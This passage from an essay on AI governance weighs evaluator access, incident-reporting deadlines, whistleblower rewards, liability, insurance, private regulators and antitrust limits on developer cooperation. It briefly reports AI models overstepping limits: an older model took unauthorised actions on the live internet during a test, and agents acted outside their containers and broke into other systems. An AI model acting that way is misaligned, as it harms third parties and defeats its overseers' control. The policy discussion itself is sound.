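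An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model will miss much of what an evaluator with access to its internal workings could find. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes weighting each hour of expert testing by the tester's access and independence. An hour with full access to the model counts as 1, while an hour through the public interface counts as 0.2. If the testers are equally independent, 2,000 hours through the public interface would count for less than 500 hours with full access. Mehta treats these weights as placeholders, but some adjustment of this kind would stop a developer from advertising thousands of hours of shallow testing.

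Government evaluators also depend on developers for access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under agreements with the companies, which officials renegotiated in 2026, according to CGTN (2026). In Britain, Anthropic declined to let the AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026). A few weeks earlier, the institute had disclosed that an older model, Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The timing does not show that Anthropic refused because of the disclosure, but any evaluator that needs a developer's permission has to consider whether an embarrassing report will affect its next request.

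Anthropic planned an independent review of that incident and three others with METR, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether the company's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. One test is whether METR can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes and still get access to the next model.

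An Illinois law will soon require AI developers to hire independent auditors, and California will begin to designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). An approved list keeps out unqualified auditors, but a developer that can choose from the list may still pick the most lenient auditor. A state could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to.

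Developers could reasonably object that a randomly chosen firm might leak their secrets, and that very few firms have the skills to audit them. If only three firms can do the work, each will expect to audit the same developers again and may avoid offending them. Random re-checks by a public body would help deter lenient audits, as long as that body also has full access.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

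Reporting rules require a developer to tell an overseer what it has noticed. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents it covers, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. At the US federal level, Mehta notes that neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has the authority to demand such reports.

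All of these deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one happened. They would not have helped during the longer part of the Medicare delay, when OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach, and they may discourage developers from looking for incidents. One solution is to require regular searches as well. If developers had to search their agents' records every 30 days and report what they found within 15 days, an overseer would hear about an incident within 45 days of it happening, provided the next search found it.

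When the law does not compel a company to answer questions, it can also answer selectively. In August 2026 the Texas congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic about its models' break-ins. He complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not released the logs he wanted or fully answered most of his questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). One of them was how often in the past year a model working inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container. The letter gives only Casar's side, and publishing raw logs could help attackers. But a confidential report to a regulator could include the count without helping them.

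Someone must then act on the reports, but they may not reach the right officials in time, as happened with the warnings about Boeing 757s. Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that would sort reports by severity and pass them to specialist groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would be independent of the developer that sent the report and have a plan ready before an incident. The clearinghouse would begin as a voluntary pilot, so at first a developer could weaken it by reporting very little.

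### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

Employees can report what a developer leaves out. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, and since August 2026 European whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees anywhere in the United States who report AI dangers or violations. None of these measures offers employees a reward for reporting.

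A reward is worth little if the penalty is small. Suppose an engineer expects to lose $2 million in shares and future pay if she speaks up, and her report has a 10% chance of leading to a fine, of which she would receive 20%. Speaking up pays only if

0.1 × 0.2 × F > $2 million,

so the fine F must exceed $100 million. Even a certain fine of $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation, would bring her only $200,000. Many people speak up for reasons other than money, but lawmakers who want rewards to work for AI would need to raise the penalties too.

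Under American securities law, a person whose tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million can already receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. An employee of Anthropic, which now has public shareholders, might qualify by showing that the company had misled investors about a danger. She would probably get nothing for reporting a danger that Anthropic had described honestly in its prospectus.

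Rewards can also tempt an employee to wait, because a larger harm may bring a larger fine and so a larger reward. Paying only the first person to report makes waiting risky, since a colleague may report first. The best evidence that rewards work comes from American healthcare fraud, where the government could calculate how much money it had lost. It is much harder to put a price on a safety test that a developer skipped, so paying employees a share of the money recovered may not work as well for AI.

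### Liability and compulsory insurance

People injured by an AI system can sue its developer under existing American law, but they usually have to prove that the developer was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the injury. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made such claims easier. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

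Liability strengthens the penalty, but a disaster could easily cost more than any developer can pay. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $10 million, so it has little reason to spend $50 million removing the danger.

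Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests making up the difference with extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If the same weakness has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing a minor break-in, adding $900 million to the damages for each break-in would raise the developer's expected liability by $90 million, to the full $100 million.

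Weil's idea would give developers a reason to take near misses seriously, but also to hide them. American courts might not award the large punitive damages it calls for, because the Supreme Court has indicated that such damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss. A break-in that cost its victim $1 million would normally justify less than $10 million in punitive damages. Legislators would probably have to authorise larger awards.

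Compulsory insurance is another way around the penalty cap, if the insurer can tell how careful the developer is. Neither SB 53 nor the White House accord requires it. American nuclear operators must each buy about $500 million of cover and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion. Because they share this cost, they have a reason to watch one another's safety.

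An insurer can set a sensible premium only if it can estimate the risk. No AI system has caused a trillion-dollar disaster, but an insurer can learn almost nothing about a 1-in-10,000 risk from a few years without one. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. No private insurer could cover all of a trillion-dollar loss, so taxpayers would probably bear the rest. A developer could also weaken insurance as a form of oversight by lobbying for a low limit on its cover.

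### Competing private regulators

A developer might also accept more oversight in exchange for less liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball wants these bodies to compete because nobody yet knows which way of overseeing AI works best.

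Ball thinks a central government regulator would be a poor choice for both practical and political reasons. AI changes quickly, and rules can miss the next development. For example, many early proposals applied only to models above a certain size or training cost. He points out that many of these proposals would have missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to additional training after the initial run. He would regulate the company instead of the model, so that the rules would also cover models it uses internally.

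Ball recognises that competition could also lead private regulators to lower their standards to attract developers. His proposal includes safeguards, and the government would oversee the regulators. But a regulator that loses its income when a developer leaves has the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat.

Another difficulty is that developers will join Ball's scheme only if they expect lawsuits to cost them more than certification. Suppose certification costs $15 million a year. A developer that expects to pay $40 million a year for customers' misuse will join, but not one that expects to pay only $2 million because victims can rarely trace the harm to its model. The scheme therefore gives developers the least reason to join where the correction signal is weakest. The protection also covers only customers' misuse, so it wouldn't help a developer whose own agents break into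 another company's systems.

Defenders of the scheme can reply that a regulator with imperfect incentives may still be better than having none, as now. Private bodies could also pay enough to hire people who understand the models. Mehta describes a related proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government audits private regulators and sets the results they must achieve. A public coordinator could combine the regulators' reports to spot dangers that affect several developers.

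### Self-regulation or a public agency

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to fund a private body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to coordinate testing before release and incident reporting, according to Austin (2026) in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed such a body that summer, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the proposal. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

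FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a public agency, the SEC, supervises it. SAFA has no such supervisor. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the campaign group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA polices stockbrokers adequately even under SEC supervision. This is a strong objection to relying on SAFA alone, but a weaker one to having it write technical standards that a public agency could enforce.

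Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses the need to make developers' decisions serve the public interest. His objection to self-regulation applies more to SAFA and the accord than to Ball's scheme, because Ball would have the government authorise the private regulators, and it could presumably replace them. A supporter of self-regulation could answer that developers understand the dangers best and can agree on standards in months, while Congress may take years.

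Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They propose such a broad remit because they think AI's problems are connected to those of search engines, app stores and cloud computing. They argue that until the agency exists, the government is building up "regulatory debt" by stretching laws written for other purposes. The agency's breadth is also a weakness, since every large technology company would have a reason to influence its leadership. But a narrow agency might have less power over an AI developer that also sells cloud computing and advertising.

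In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), the computer scientist Rui-Jie Yew and the political economist Brian Judge see a different danger in leaving safety to developers. They argue that companies can use safety measures to keep regulation away, for instance by using evaluations and techniques for aligning models to steer officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The reaction to the accord gives this argument some support. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), investors and founders in San Francisco were delighted by the White House's stance.

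The best reply is that a safety measure can be both useful and convenient for the company. Voluntary measures can also become the basis for law. SB 53 requires developers to follow safety frameworks like those some had first published voluntarily, and the accord states that its measures may eventually become law. Observers could test the claim by checking whether a developer offers a safeguard in place of a rule or supports a rule requiring it.

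### Regulators who abuse their power

Public oversight is also risky, because a government can use its power over developers for purposes other than safety. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Within weeks, officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

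In September Trump threatened developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. The government was using its power to discourage caution, so a company that wanted to delay a dangerous model would have been safer with a weaker regulator.

Supporters of an agency can answer that these events happened when there was no such agency. A statute could require officials to publish their reasons, limit the orders they may give and let companies appeal to a court. These safeguards would help only if the agency could refuse the president's instructions, which is difficult if the president can dismiss its head at any time.

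Having several independent overseers offers some protection against both a captured regulator and an abusive one. If three overseers each have a 30% chance of discovering a violation, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one discovers it is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

A company that wanted to escape oversight would have to influence all three overseers. A second overseer may also be stricter than the first, as federal bank supervisors were. But if all three rely on the same report from the AI developer, their combined chance of detecting a problem stays close to 30%. Each may also assume that another is already investigating.

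AI developers already face several overseers, including American states, federal agencies and the European Commission. A company can weaken this oversight by persuading one government to overrule the others. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to curb states' power to regulate AI. OpenAI has proposed putting recent and pending state laws into a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) calls "reverse federalism". The framework could extend protections to people in states that have none. But if Congress also stopped states from going further, developers would have fewer officials to convince.

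### Whether developers may restrain one another

Developers know more about each other's technology than most officials do, so they might oversee one another well. For example, they could agree not to release a certain kind of model until it passes a test. American antitrust law limits such agreements because companies that agree to hold back a product normally harm their customers.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

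The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and several executives expressing the same opinion in public is not usually enough. If they succeed, the companies could owe three times their customers' losses. If a six-month slowdown made a chatbot worth $1 a month less to each of 50 million subscribers, the loss would be $300 million and the damages $900 million.

The companies could not easily defend an agreement by showing that it made AI safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. Sharing test methods is much easier to defend than agreeing on when to release a model.

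Under the accord, the companies are to meet regularly to set safety standards. Austin thinks this resembles a soft antitrust waiver, which the administration could withdraw from cooperation it dislikes. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission attended the signing and revealed the next morning that his agency was investigating several signatories. The accord also does not stop private customers from suing. In *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

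A slowdown ordered by Congress would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. It would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement.
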